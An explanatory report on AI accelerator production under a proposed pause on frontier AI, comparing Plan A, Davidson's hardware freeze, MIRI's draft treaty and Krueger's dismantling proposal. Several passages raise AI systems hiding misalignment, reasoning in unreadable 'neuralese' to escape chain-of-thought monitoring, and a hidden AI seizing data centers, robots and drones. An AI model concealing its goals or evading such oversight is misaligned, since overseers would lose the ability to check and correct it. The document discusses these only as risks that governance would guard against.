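# AI chip production during a pause and the hardware overhang at restart

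## How AI chips are made, and what a pause would and would not stop

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Some researchers, campaigners and technologists want governments to be able to pause frontier AI, the development of the most capable models, for a year or more. Such a pause would not necessarily stop factories from making accelerators. If production continues, developers will have more computing power when the pause ends than when it began, and AI capabilities could rise quickly once they start using it. If production stops, developers will have less computing power at restart than if it had continued, but someone will have to pay for the idle plants and supply will take time to recover.

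What a government could stop, and how soon, depends on where in the production chain it steps in.

### From design to server

Production starts with a design, and Nvidia dominates that step. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, puts Nvidia's share of accelerators at about 86 percent. AMD sells a rival line. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon develops its Trainium chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. These designers lay out the circuits with specialist software, and three vendors hold 74 percent of the market for it. The designers then send the layout to a contract manufacturer.

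TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all advanced chips. Its fabrication plants, or fabs, build the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project the pattern of one layer onto it, etch the pattern into the surface, and repeat the process for each layer. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, a fact that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites in arguing that inspectors could monitor the supply chain. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a custom variant of TSMC's N4 process. The trade site Wccftech reports that virtually all N4 production is in Taiwan and that TSMC's Arizona plant is expected to add more. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the bare rectangles of silicon that do the computing.

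A die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks beside the die. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in their own plants, and the largest of them has about 57 percent of the market. But *HBM4E und HBM5*, from the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, reports that the HBM4 generation moves the bottom layer of the stack from a memory process to TSMC's N12 logic process. A rule that closed TSMC's AI lines could therefore affect some memory production too.

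Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory in one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets dies and HBM stacks side by side on a layer of dense wiring and mounts that layer on a base. TSMC does roughly 90 percent of this work. Packaging and memory, more than die production, limited how many accelerators the industry could make in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most advanced logic dies go into phones, computers and other products, which a rule aimed at AI would not affect. By September 2026, die production was also constrained. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's two most advanced processes and its packaging were all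 in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity.

TSMC's partners, such as King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), SPIL and Amkor, then test the chips. Finally, manufacturers build the accelerators into servers and racks, adding the networking, power and cooling parts. These manufacturers include Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which NVIDIA lists among its system makers, as well as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell.

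### Unfinished chips on the first day of a pause

An order to stop would catch chips at each of these stages. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components dataset contains some of the most detailed public estimates of the timing, which Epoch AI needs to work out which quarter's wafers went into each quarter's sales.

| Stage | Weeks before sale of the accelerator | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer leaves the fab | 10 | 8–14 |
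| HBM goes into the package | 8 | 8–16 |
| Die enters CoWoS packaging | 8 | 6–10 |

The ten weeks begin when the wafer leaves the fab, so they exclude the time it spent there. Recent public figures for that time are scarce. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a Semiconductor Industry Association page from February 2021 and warns that the page's lead times do not measure fabs in 2026. Epoch AI's shorter analysis places the fabrication of logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment. The two figures may differ because they count from different points in fabrication, or because the estimate was revised.

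Server assembly adds a little more time. Nvidia's operations chief, Deb Shoquist, says better tracking of each chip cut the time between a chip leaving TSMC and a finished system leaving Foxconn or Wistron from five weeks to two (HeadTopics, *NVIDIAとTSMC、Foxconnが築く20年のサプライチェーン体制*). On Epoch AI's central estimate, about ten weeks of output has left the fab but not yet been sold on any given day. Including fabrication and server assembly, the pipeline probably holds four months of output or more.

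Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check in dollars. In January 2026 the company held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at manufacturing cost: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of this, or $15 billion to $17 billion, to data-center GPUs. It also assumes that about 70 percent of the work in process had already reached packaging, though in its shorter analysis it assumes half. These figures exclude wafers still in TSMC's fabs because, by Epoch AI's interpretation, Nvidia counts a die only after receiving it.

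Finished chips can also sit unused because of policy. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once export approval came.

The effects of a production rule would therefore depend heavily on which step it covered. If it barred only new wafer starts, the line would keep delivering accelerators for months. If it barred packaging, manufacturers could still stockpile dies and memory stacks, and once the ban lifted, TSMC could begin turning them into accelerators within about eight weeks. If it barred only sales, finished chips would accumulate in warehouses.

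Industry reports, such as *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), also give lead times of seven to nine months for packaging equipment. This is the wait for new factory tools, which affects how fast TSMC can expand. Packaging a chip takes far less time.

### Stock and flow

A stock is an amount that exists on a given date, and a flow is an amount per month or per year. The installed stock is all usable AI accelerators in existence. Since a new accelerator can do the work of several old ones, analysts count the stock in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

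Factory figures are nearly always rates, such as wafers per month. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports in *TSMC alcanza sus objetivos antes de tiempo* that TSMC was nearing 180,000 wafer starts a month on its 3-nanometer process in 2026, up from 120,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2025. A wafer start is a wafer entering the production line, and its chips are finished months later. Epoch AI reached a similar figure for late 2025 by dividing TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometer wafers by an estimated price per wafer, which gave about 400,000 wafers for the last quarter, or about 133,000 a month.

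The link between the two quantities is simple. If S(0) is the installed stock when a pause begins, F the number of accelerators that factories add each month, T the length of the pause in months and R the number that fail or go out of service, then the stock at the end is

S(T) = S(0) + F × T − R.

This treats F as constant. In practice it has been rising steeply, so the formula understates what two more years of expansion would add.

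The number of unfinished chips is the number entering the line each month multiplied by the months each one spends there. Epoch AI's figures put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at about 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. If each wafer takes eight weeks, between 120,000 and 140,000 are in progress at any moment, each carrying several accelerators. That number grows with capacity, which Epoch AI expects to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Chen reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.

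### Training pause, use pause and production halt

People use the word "pause" for rules that act on quite different parts of this system.

A training pause stops the development of more capable models but not the production or use of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing resources so that nobody could train dangerously powerful systems. Existing models could still serve customers, so their owners would still earn money from them and have a reason to order accelerators. Many of those accelerators could switch from serving customers to training on the day the pause ended.

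A use pause goes further and switches off most AI chips for a time, including those that run chatbots and coding tools as well as those used for training. Chip factories could legally keep operating, but customers might not keep buying chips they had to leave switched off.

A production halt stops new accelerators from being made, so F falls to zero once those already in production are finished. It does not change S(0). Developers could keep training increasingly capable models on the accelerators they already own, and could use better algorithms to get more out of them. A production halt alone therefore limits how fast AI development can grow but does not pause it. Pausing development as well would require a limit on training or use.

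### Buterin's pause button

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a use pause in his essay *d/acc* (January 2025). He offered it as a fallback in case legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. The goal is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period, though governments might never do so. He argues that a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

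In the more advanced version of Buterin's scheme, each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware contains a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures work for all devices, so the three bodies cannot authorize one machine without authorizing every other. Buterin values this because it makes exemptions difficult, especially for militaries. He leaves out consumer devices, which is one reason he aims to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent rather than entirely.

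The essay doesn't say whether chip production should stop or continue. It mentions production only in passing, when Buterin says that AI hardware "that gets produced" could carry the control chip. Chips made before the scheme began would lack the control, so the button would become effective only as new production replaced or outgrew the old stock. Halting production too early would leave a stock of chips that the signatures could not switch off, and governments would have to fall back on cruder means, such as the registration and location checks that Buterin also mentions.

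The all-or-nothing design also matters when the pause ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of computing power, factories add 5 a month, and the pause leaves 5 units running. If the new chips stay locked too, 220 units exist after two years. When the signatures resume, usable computing power rises to 44 times its level during the pause and 2.2 times its level the day before the pause began. If the factories had stopped on the first day, usable computing power would rise to 20 times its level during the pause, which would only return it to the starting level. Buterin describes no setting between locked and unlocked, so under his scheme as written the whole stock would come back in the same week.

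Buterin calls the idea a temporary stopgap. He writes that a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Since his scheme exempts laptops, even a perfectly enforced button would become less effective as consumer hardware and algorithms improved. He still backed the proposal in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on AI data centers. Buterin replied that policymakers should build an emergency capability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent rather than slow AI down now, as reported in Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. This is consistent with letting factories keep working until an emergency, but he does not say what they should do once one begins.

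### Hardware overhang and software overhang

The reserve in the example above is a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that accumulates while its use is restricted and that developers can use at once when the restriction ends. Similarly, a software overhang consists of better algorithms that researchers find during a pause but have not yet applied to frontier models. The effects of the two overhangs multiply. If the stock of chips triples during a pause and a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a developer with the same share of the stock as before can do six times as much.

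A hardware overhang has three possible sources, though writers on the subject often treat hardware progress as one thing. The most obvious source is more chips. Factories supply them for as long as they run, and a production halt cuts off that supply except for chips already in production.

Another is better chips. Engineers can keep improving designs under any of the three pauses unless a rule also covers research. Hardwareluxx reports that in TSMC's plans for memory, the data rate of each connection rises from 10 gigabits per second in HBM4 to 16 in HBM4E and at least 32 in HBM5. If a pause halted production but not research, the fabs could restart with a more advanced design than the one they were making when they stopped.

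Cheaper chips are the remaining source. Prices can fall because manufacturing improves, or because demand drops while the factories' capacity stays the same. In 2026 prices were under upward pressure instead, and TSMC was considering raising its CoWoS prices by 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A pause that removed many buyers could push prices down, and each developer's budget would then buy more computing power at restart.

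These sources act at different speeds. Only chips that exist on the last day of a pause can run on the first day after it. Better designs and lower prices add computing power only after manufacturers have made the new chips, packaged them and built them into servers, so they speed up growth in the months and years after the restart. Developers could apply a better algorithm on the first day to whatever chips they had, so even a strict production halt could end with a considerable software overhang.

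## The case for continuing to make chips under inspection

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which chip factories keep running through ten years of restraint on AI. The group calls it Plan A because it is recommending this course, though it does not predict that governments will follow it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo from the same month, gives the team's odds of something like Plan A as 5 to 20 percent.

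In the story, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans in every field) in 2030. The American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. From about 2030 they restrain software progress (new algorithms and training methods) and steer companies toward improving their models mainly by training them on more chips. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate until about 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. They hold it there for about five years while researchers and huge numbers of these AI systems work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to reliably pursue what people intend.

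Plan A is a kind of training pause, partial at first and then firm, that does not halt chip production. It still limits production, because countries trade permits for computing power so that the economy doubles no more than once a year.

### From the factory to an audited data center

Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to Plan A and co-wrote the team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, describes the plan's hardware controls in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would order chip designers and manufacturers to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors into the factories to check. They would trace the chips already in use through sales records and large data centers' electricity use. The team estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. They would then move old and new chips into licensed data centers,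 which the other country's auditors could inspect.

A later essay, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the duties at each step. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips, and the data centers that house them would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would also need permission to resell. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them, much as any one of the three bodies in Buterin's scheme could by withholding its signature. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. Some of the paperwork already exists. He points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and send chips to an outside laboratory for performance tests, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China.

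Controlling the factories looks like the easiest part of inspection, because production is so concentrated at TSMC that inspectors would have few sites to watch and could count finished units as they left. But the usefulness of that count depends on how well the chips are tracked afterward, because an accelerator can still go missing on the way to its data center. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other country's declaration of what it owned at the start. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is not on track.

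Phones and laptops, whose chips come from many of the same factories, are exempt at first. The team estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all today's phones and computers, which would be very hard to hide. If consumer production were heading for about twice its current level, the team would cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Astral Codex Ten estimates that production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and an AI-driven boom would bring the date forward. The controls might therefore have to extend to much of TSMC's other business before Plan A ended.

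### Why the authors prefer more chips to better algorithms

A company can make a model more capable by training it on more chips or by finding a better method. Kokotajlo's team wants most of the gain to come from chips, partly because they expect the resulting models to be easier to oversee. Developers already have models write out their intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before answering, and a person or another AI can check those steps for signs of deception. A larger model built by familiar methods can keep reasoning in words, but a new method might make a smaller model just as capable by letting it reason in "neuralese", an internal code of numbers that people cannot read.

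Tom Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), criticizes the plan but accepts this point and calls it "a big deal". The argument assumes that a model's written reasoning will remain a fair guide to what it is doing as the model grows. Kokotajlo himself warns that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. The plan therefore also confines AI systems to guarded data centers, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them constantly. Davidson adds that developers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, unless governments mean to ban them forever. Until then, the banned methods form a software overhang that anyone who breaks the agreement could use.

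The other reason for preferring chips is that governments can count them, while ideas spread. A simple formula shows why this matters for secret projects. Let C be the number of chips a project has and A the amount of useful work its algorithms get from each chip. Its effective computing power is then

E = C × A.

In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), the group's list of open questions, a member of the team says the plan deliberately expands computing power because algorithms reach covert projects and computing power does not. As a hypothetical example, suppose the legal projects have 100 chips, a hidden project has 1, and all of them start with the same algorithms. If researchers publish a method that gets ten times as much work from each chip, the legal projects can do the work of 1,000 of the original chips, and the hidden project can do the work of 10. If the legal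 projects instead buy enough chips to have 1,000, they make the same gain, but the hidden project stays at 1.

The plan makes leakage more likely by requiring companies to publish how they train their models. The authors accept this risk because openness lets outsiders check for dangerous practices and reduces the profit in finding a better algorithm first. How much a hidden project would gain depends on the kind of idea. It could copy a new model architecture from a paper, but would struggle to reproduce a huge library of training exercises or use software written for chips it does not have. A reader in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion estimates, without giving data, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a small hidden project could use only a fraction of what it read, and letting software improve would be less dangerous than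 the argument implies.

Plan A also needs regulators who can slow algorithmic progress, and another participant doubts that they could. In the participant's invented example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about its training data, and academics notice that its model has become subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are busy with complaints ranging from bias to a data center's effect on fish. By the time they act, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The participant expects such a regime to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two and would rather have governments control GPUs and fabs, which are physical objects.

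The team has partly conceded this point. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, agreed on a podcast that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown in algorithms must come from regulation, because openness alone might not be enough. *Additional research for Plan A* also acknowledges that limiting computing power instead of algorithms would make the plan easier to enforce. The fact that chips are easy to count therefore supports a cap on chip production at least as well as it supports continued growth.

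### Services, growth and safety research

Under Plan A, AI companies keep selling their products and training new ones below the ceiling. On Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, co-author Thomas Larsen says that widely used AI is much less risky than AI that a company uses to improve AI. The team wants wider use and expects the economy to grow with it, by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33. Part of the proceeds would fund a payment to every citizen as jobs disappeared.

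Existing services could continue without anything like this expansion. A participant in the launch discussion believes that most GPUs fail after about five years of use. If so, factories would need to replace roughly a fifth of the installed stock each year to keep it level. The economic case for making more depends on the growth forecast. *Additional research for Plan A* contrasts that forecast with mainstream economists' view that growth will stay near 3 percent. If the economists are right, capping production at the replacement level would cost far less than the team supposes.

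The authors' stronger reason to expand chip production is safety research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that humans alone would probably not solve alignment in ten years. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working a hundred times faster than a person, could plausibly do it in a few years. Running more of these researchers would require more chips.

Alexander argues that an agreement between rivals will probably not last many decades, and cites two arms-control deals. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a pause on AI is likely to fail eventually, a world that spends it with few chips and weak AI may gain little from it.

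This reasoning requires the AIs doing the research to be honest enough to help before anyone has solved alignment. Alexander calls that "a bootstraps problem". He answers that models at this level may not yet be dangerously misaligned, and that the guarded data centers should contain them if they are. The chips also remain available for other work. Kokotajlo accepts that the extra computing power would speed up the race that followed if the agreement collapsed. To prepare for that, he proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's new data centers.

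### A hidden project in a world with many chips or few

In the launch discussion, a reader asked why governments willing to carry out Plan A would not dismantle the supply chain instead. They could destroy many of the existing GPUs, the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment that makes those machines, and disperse the engineers. The reader expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years if the agreement then failed.

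A member of the AI Futures Project, replying for the team, called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of a secret project with about 100,000 GPUs. Such a project might be decisive in a world without chip factories, whereas under Plan A it would bring little strategic advantage because the legal projects would have far more chips. In the reply's scenario for 2040 without chip factories, the economy has recovered and talks on how to restart AI safely have stalled. The secret project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times better since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. The team member did not think it obvious which plan would do better.

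The team also estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. The central estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. That may not be far from 100,000 GPUs, since a GPU made at the end of the decade may equal several H100s. According to Alexander, the team calculates that such a hidden project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, the very fast growth that begins when AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

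A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Davidson cites the team's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Suppose the hidden project has 1 percent of the world's chips, and the leading company would have had 20 percent without a deal. With a twentieth of the leader's chips, the project would need about eight years to do what the leader could have done in one.

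That delay would shrink if somebody found an algorithm that needed few chips. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone defending the plan replies that sudden improvements in architecture that work far below frontier scale have been rare. But Plan A deliberately holds back algorithmic progress, so a hidden team may have more easy discoveries left to make. Another skeptic compares the central estimate of hidden chips, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with the human brain. If a brain performs about one petaFLOP, or a thousand trillion operations, per second, those chips would match more than a million brains. Nobody knows how to use chips that efficiently, but the comparison suggests that a hidden stock could be dangerous even if it were a tiny share of the total.

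A large stock of legal chips mainly protects against one country getting ahead of the other. It may offer much less protection against a small project that loses control of a superintelligence. The legal AI systems would be more numerous, but the capability ceiling would keep them at the level of human experts.

The reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain was less worried about secret projects. If GPUs wear out in about five years, a hidden team would run short of working chips unless it could get new ones. Under Plan A, factories would still be making chips that smugglers could steal. The reader also put the chance that spies would discover a secret project at over 70 percent, and expected that governments that had blown up their own EUV machines would bomb it. Another participant was not persuaded that fear of AI would prevent cheating, since either country could still gain power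 by building an AI slightly stronger than the treaty allowed.

The two sides also disagree about what a hidden AI could do once it existed. The reader argued that in a world with few chips and robots, it would have to build up an industry first, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, it could try to take over existing data centers, robots and drones. The 100,000-GPU argument holds only if the legal AI systems and their guards could stop the hidden AI.

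## The case for capping or stopping chip production

Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought calls the chips built under Plan A "dry tinder" in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He worries that if the agreement collapsed, these chips would make an intelligence explosion many times faster than if governments had never intervened. He and several others would rather limit the supply of chips, with proposals ranging from a freeze on new capacity to closing the factories and scrapping the machines inside.

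### Freezing hardware while software improves

Davidson would reverse Plan A's choice between chips and algorithms. Governments would ban building new computing capacity and fabs, and capability would then rise slowly through better software. In the formula E = C × A, C would stay fixed while A rose.

Davidson's alternative would also change the order of the safety research. Under Plan A, researchers first build very capable models that reason in readable text, and those models later work out how to align systems that think in neuralese. Davidson would have researchers attempt neuralese earlier, with help from weaker models. He concedes that this is probably less safe. But a government that broke the agreement would have fewer chips to race with, so the others could go slowly or stop at less risk.

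Davidson does not claim to know which danger is greater, but he argues that starting with software keeps more options open. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors can eliminate hidden projects, whether one country could detect and stop another's cheating quickly enough, or whether developers can write frontier software that thieves cannot use, though governments will learn more over time. If they have frozen hardware, they can still allow more chips later if they find that they cannot trust neuralese models. But if they have built up an enormous stock of chips that they turn out to be unable to police, they will have to destroy data centers and fabs that people depend on, and Davidson expects great reluctance to do that. He notes that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

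This asymmetry holds for chips but not for algorithms, because no government can make researchers forget a method. Suppose software improves tenfold during a freeze, and governments then lose confidence in the new systems and allow ten times as many chips instead. Anyone who broke the rules could then use both, and would have 100 times the effective computing power they had when the freeze began. Switching to hardware later would therefore be riskier than starting with it. It would also be slow, as Davidson admits, because companies would first have to build the capacity.

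He also concedes that algorithms leak to hidden projects. To limit this, he suggests better security at the companies, a preference for algorithms that work only at large scale, and software tailored so closely to the legal projects' chips that it runs badly on anything else. The last suggestion fits poorly with a freeze, because a hidden project would probably hold chips diverted before the agreement, and the legal projects would still be using the same chip models. Companies would need to make new chips to tailor chips and software to each other.

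A freeze would also roughly fix each country's share of the world's AI computing power. Davidson puts the United States' share at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent before the deal, and at 35 and 20 percent in 2040 under Plan A. He regards China's gain as a serious drawback of Plan A and would like a variant that keeps the present balance. A freeze would do that, but it would give the Chinese government less reason to sign.

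Davidson sets no end date for the freeze, which would last until governments had learned enough to choose. He also does not discuss ordinary electronics. Existing fabs could presumably keep making chips for phones and laptops, but a ban on every new advanced fab would limit that supply as demand grew, unless governments exempted plants that made no AI chips.

### Plan A*: scarce chips as a brake on research

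Under Davidson's freeze, regulators would have to control the pace of software progress by some other means. Under a related idea, Plan A*, the chip shortage would itself slow software progress. The name comes from a comment in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, apparently by a staff member of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and helped produce Plan A. Kokotajlo's team did not include Plan A* among its published options, but another participant in the discussion ranked it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

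The commenter would keep much of Plan A but rely mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power. Companies could keep looking for better algorithms but would find them more slowly, because testing an idea takes chips. The commenter thinks that in many cases these restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years, but gives no calculation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. As a rough calculation, 15 years of research at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. If scarce chips slowed research to a third of its usual speed, the reduction would still be a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Developers' computing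 power was growing quickly in the years the estimate covers, so progress under a cap would probably be slower even without further restrictions. But researchers could keep running experiments on the chips already installed. To gain 15 years or more, governments might have to hold production below the rate at which old chips fail.

Such a long restriction would eventually extend to ordinary electronics. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful attempt so far to train a model on scattered computers at about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. If the computation needed kept falling by a factor of three each year, a project of that size could match today's frontier in a little over six years. Slower research would delay this, but over 30 years governments would probably have to choose between limiting consumer hardware and restricting algorithms after all.

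Plan A* has one clear advantage over Plan A: with fewer chips in the world, an unexpected breakthrough would do less. A participant in the launch discussion points out that if Plan A holds algorithms back while the number of chips grows, such a breakthrough will have far more hardware to run on.

People who favor scarcity also tend to reject the main argument for abundance, which is that huge numbers of AI systems could do the safety research. Another participant argues that the most promising alignment work is theoretical and will need almost no computing power for decades, so a shortage would hold back AI companies without slowing that work. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. If so, extra chips would add little safety. Kokotajlo thinks people alone would probably not solve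 alignment in ten years, and in that case the years that Plan A* gained might be largely wasted. The case for a production cap depends heavily on which of them is closer to right, and neither has much direct evidence.

### What factories could make under MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI, a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, does not think limits on chips alone would work for long. Its draft would have governments inspect any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling threefold each year, a single H100 could do the work of all 16 after about two and a half years. MIRI would therefore have governments restrict research on algorithms too. Governments would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below the scale of today's largest models.

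The draft's production rules, however, are milder than Davidson's freeze. Factories in member countries may keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track every one. Under Article VI, inspectors from a new Coalition Technical Body would monitor logic die and HBM production, testing, packaging and assembly, then track each new chip to a declared data center. If they cannot do this at a plant, or have not yet started, the plant must stop making AI chips until the body approves the arrangements.

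Sales depend on what the product is and who is buying:

| Product | Between member countries | To non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of refusal |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only by consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of refusal |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with the technical body's authorization |

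The Executive Council governs the agreement and at first consists of the United States and China. If ASML wanted to sell TSMC an EUV machine for making AI chips, both governments would have to agree. MIRI is stricter about equipment than about chips because AI chips last only a few years, while the machines that make them can keep producing more for many years. It worries that a country might join, build up a supply chain and then leave.

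The draft also allows, but does not require, the council to limit how many AI chips factories make each year. A limit would be meant to prevent a stockpile that a country could exploit after withdrawing, while still allowing replacement of old chips and "modest expansion" for approved uses. Since the council acts by consensus, either government could block a limit. Output could then keep growing, and a large hardware overhang could build up even though inspectors would know where the chips were.

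Even a limit at the replacement rate could let computing power grow if it counted chips rather than their capacity. Suppose a country replaced 100 old chips one for one with chips four times as powerful. It would stay within the limit while quadrupling its computing power. Article VIII partly addresses this by restricting research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. But factories could still produce any improved design that existed when the agreement began, so a limit measured in H100-equivalents would be safer.

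MIRI expects little disruption to other electronics. Inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have a large amount of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, and member countries may trade phone chips freely. The research rules could have a wider effect because TSMC makes phone processors and AI dies on related processes. A ban on better fabrication for "AI-relevant" chips might therefore also slow improvements in phones. An EUV machine can print either kind of chip, so a phone-chip factory that wanted one might have to prove that it would not use the machine to make AI chips.

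MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, makes Article VI sound harsher than the full text does. It describes chip plants as subject to monitoring "or else shut down" and leaves out the optional annual limit. The full text stops only the production of AI chips, so a plant that inspectors could not monitor might still make other products. If a plant's owners closed or converted it, monitoring would end once the technical body had overseen the change.

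MIRI's notes on the draft describe a stricter alternative, a ban on all new AI chips, in case inspectors could not track production or prevent smuggling. Governments would still need to check that the factories were idle or making something else, and the public would lose the benefits of using more chips for permitted work. MIRI also considered destroying existing chips. This would lengthen the breakout time, the period between a country deciding to build superintelligence and succeeding, because the country would first have to learn to make chips. MIRI does not think the extra time clearly justifies destroying the chips, provided that tracking works.

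The restrictions could last for decades. MIRI would lift them only under certain conditions, such as several years of success in solving alignment problems and wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. The signatories would review the agreement every three years. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, and during that year the others could act to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

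An earlier treaty draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has almost the same production clauses. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. It too lets monitored factories continue and stops AI chip production where monitoring fails. But its article on production includes no power to limit annual output, and its Executive Council has 15 members, who decide most matters by majority vote, instead of two members that must agree.

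The treaty draft also defines an "advanced computer chip" as one made on a 28-nanometer process or finer. If Anyone Builds It uses this definition to control exports. Member countries could freely make 28-nanometer or 3-nanometer chips for phones, cars and laptops and sell them to each other, but they would need permission from the new international agency to sell them to a country outside the treaty. The burden on ordinary electronics would therefore fall mainly on countries that refused to join.

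### Closing the fabs and scrapping the machines

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), AI safety researcher David Krueger proposes that governments get rid of AI chips and the fabs that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also monitor former employees in case they secretly resumed production. Krueger thinks this is feasible because the main suppliers, including Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's lenses, are in the United States or friendly territory.

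Krueger fears that if governments wait, AI will become so cheap to build that they will resort to mass surveillance to control it, or will bomb data centers after a disaster. Dismantling chip production also works less well the later it starts, because more chips will exist and more people will know how to make them. He therefore sees little value in Davidson's plan to begin cautiously and learn.

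He sets no end date, and the measure would be hard to reverse. He argues that no single employee knows how to make TSMC's chips, so the skill would disappear if the company broke up. MIRI's draft estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Supporters see that delay as the main benefit, since other countries would have years to notice and intervene. Davidson's reasoning about options implies that it is also the main risk, because a government that later decided it needed more computing power for safety research could not get it quickly.

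Krueger claims that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. A reader of his essay asks whether he means to close TSMC entirely. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2025, closing all the advanced fabs would eliminate about seven dies for other products for every one that the largest AI chip designers used. Phone makers would have to go back to older processes and compete for capacity in older plants.

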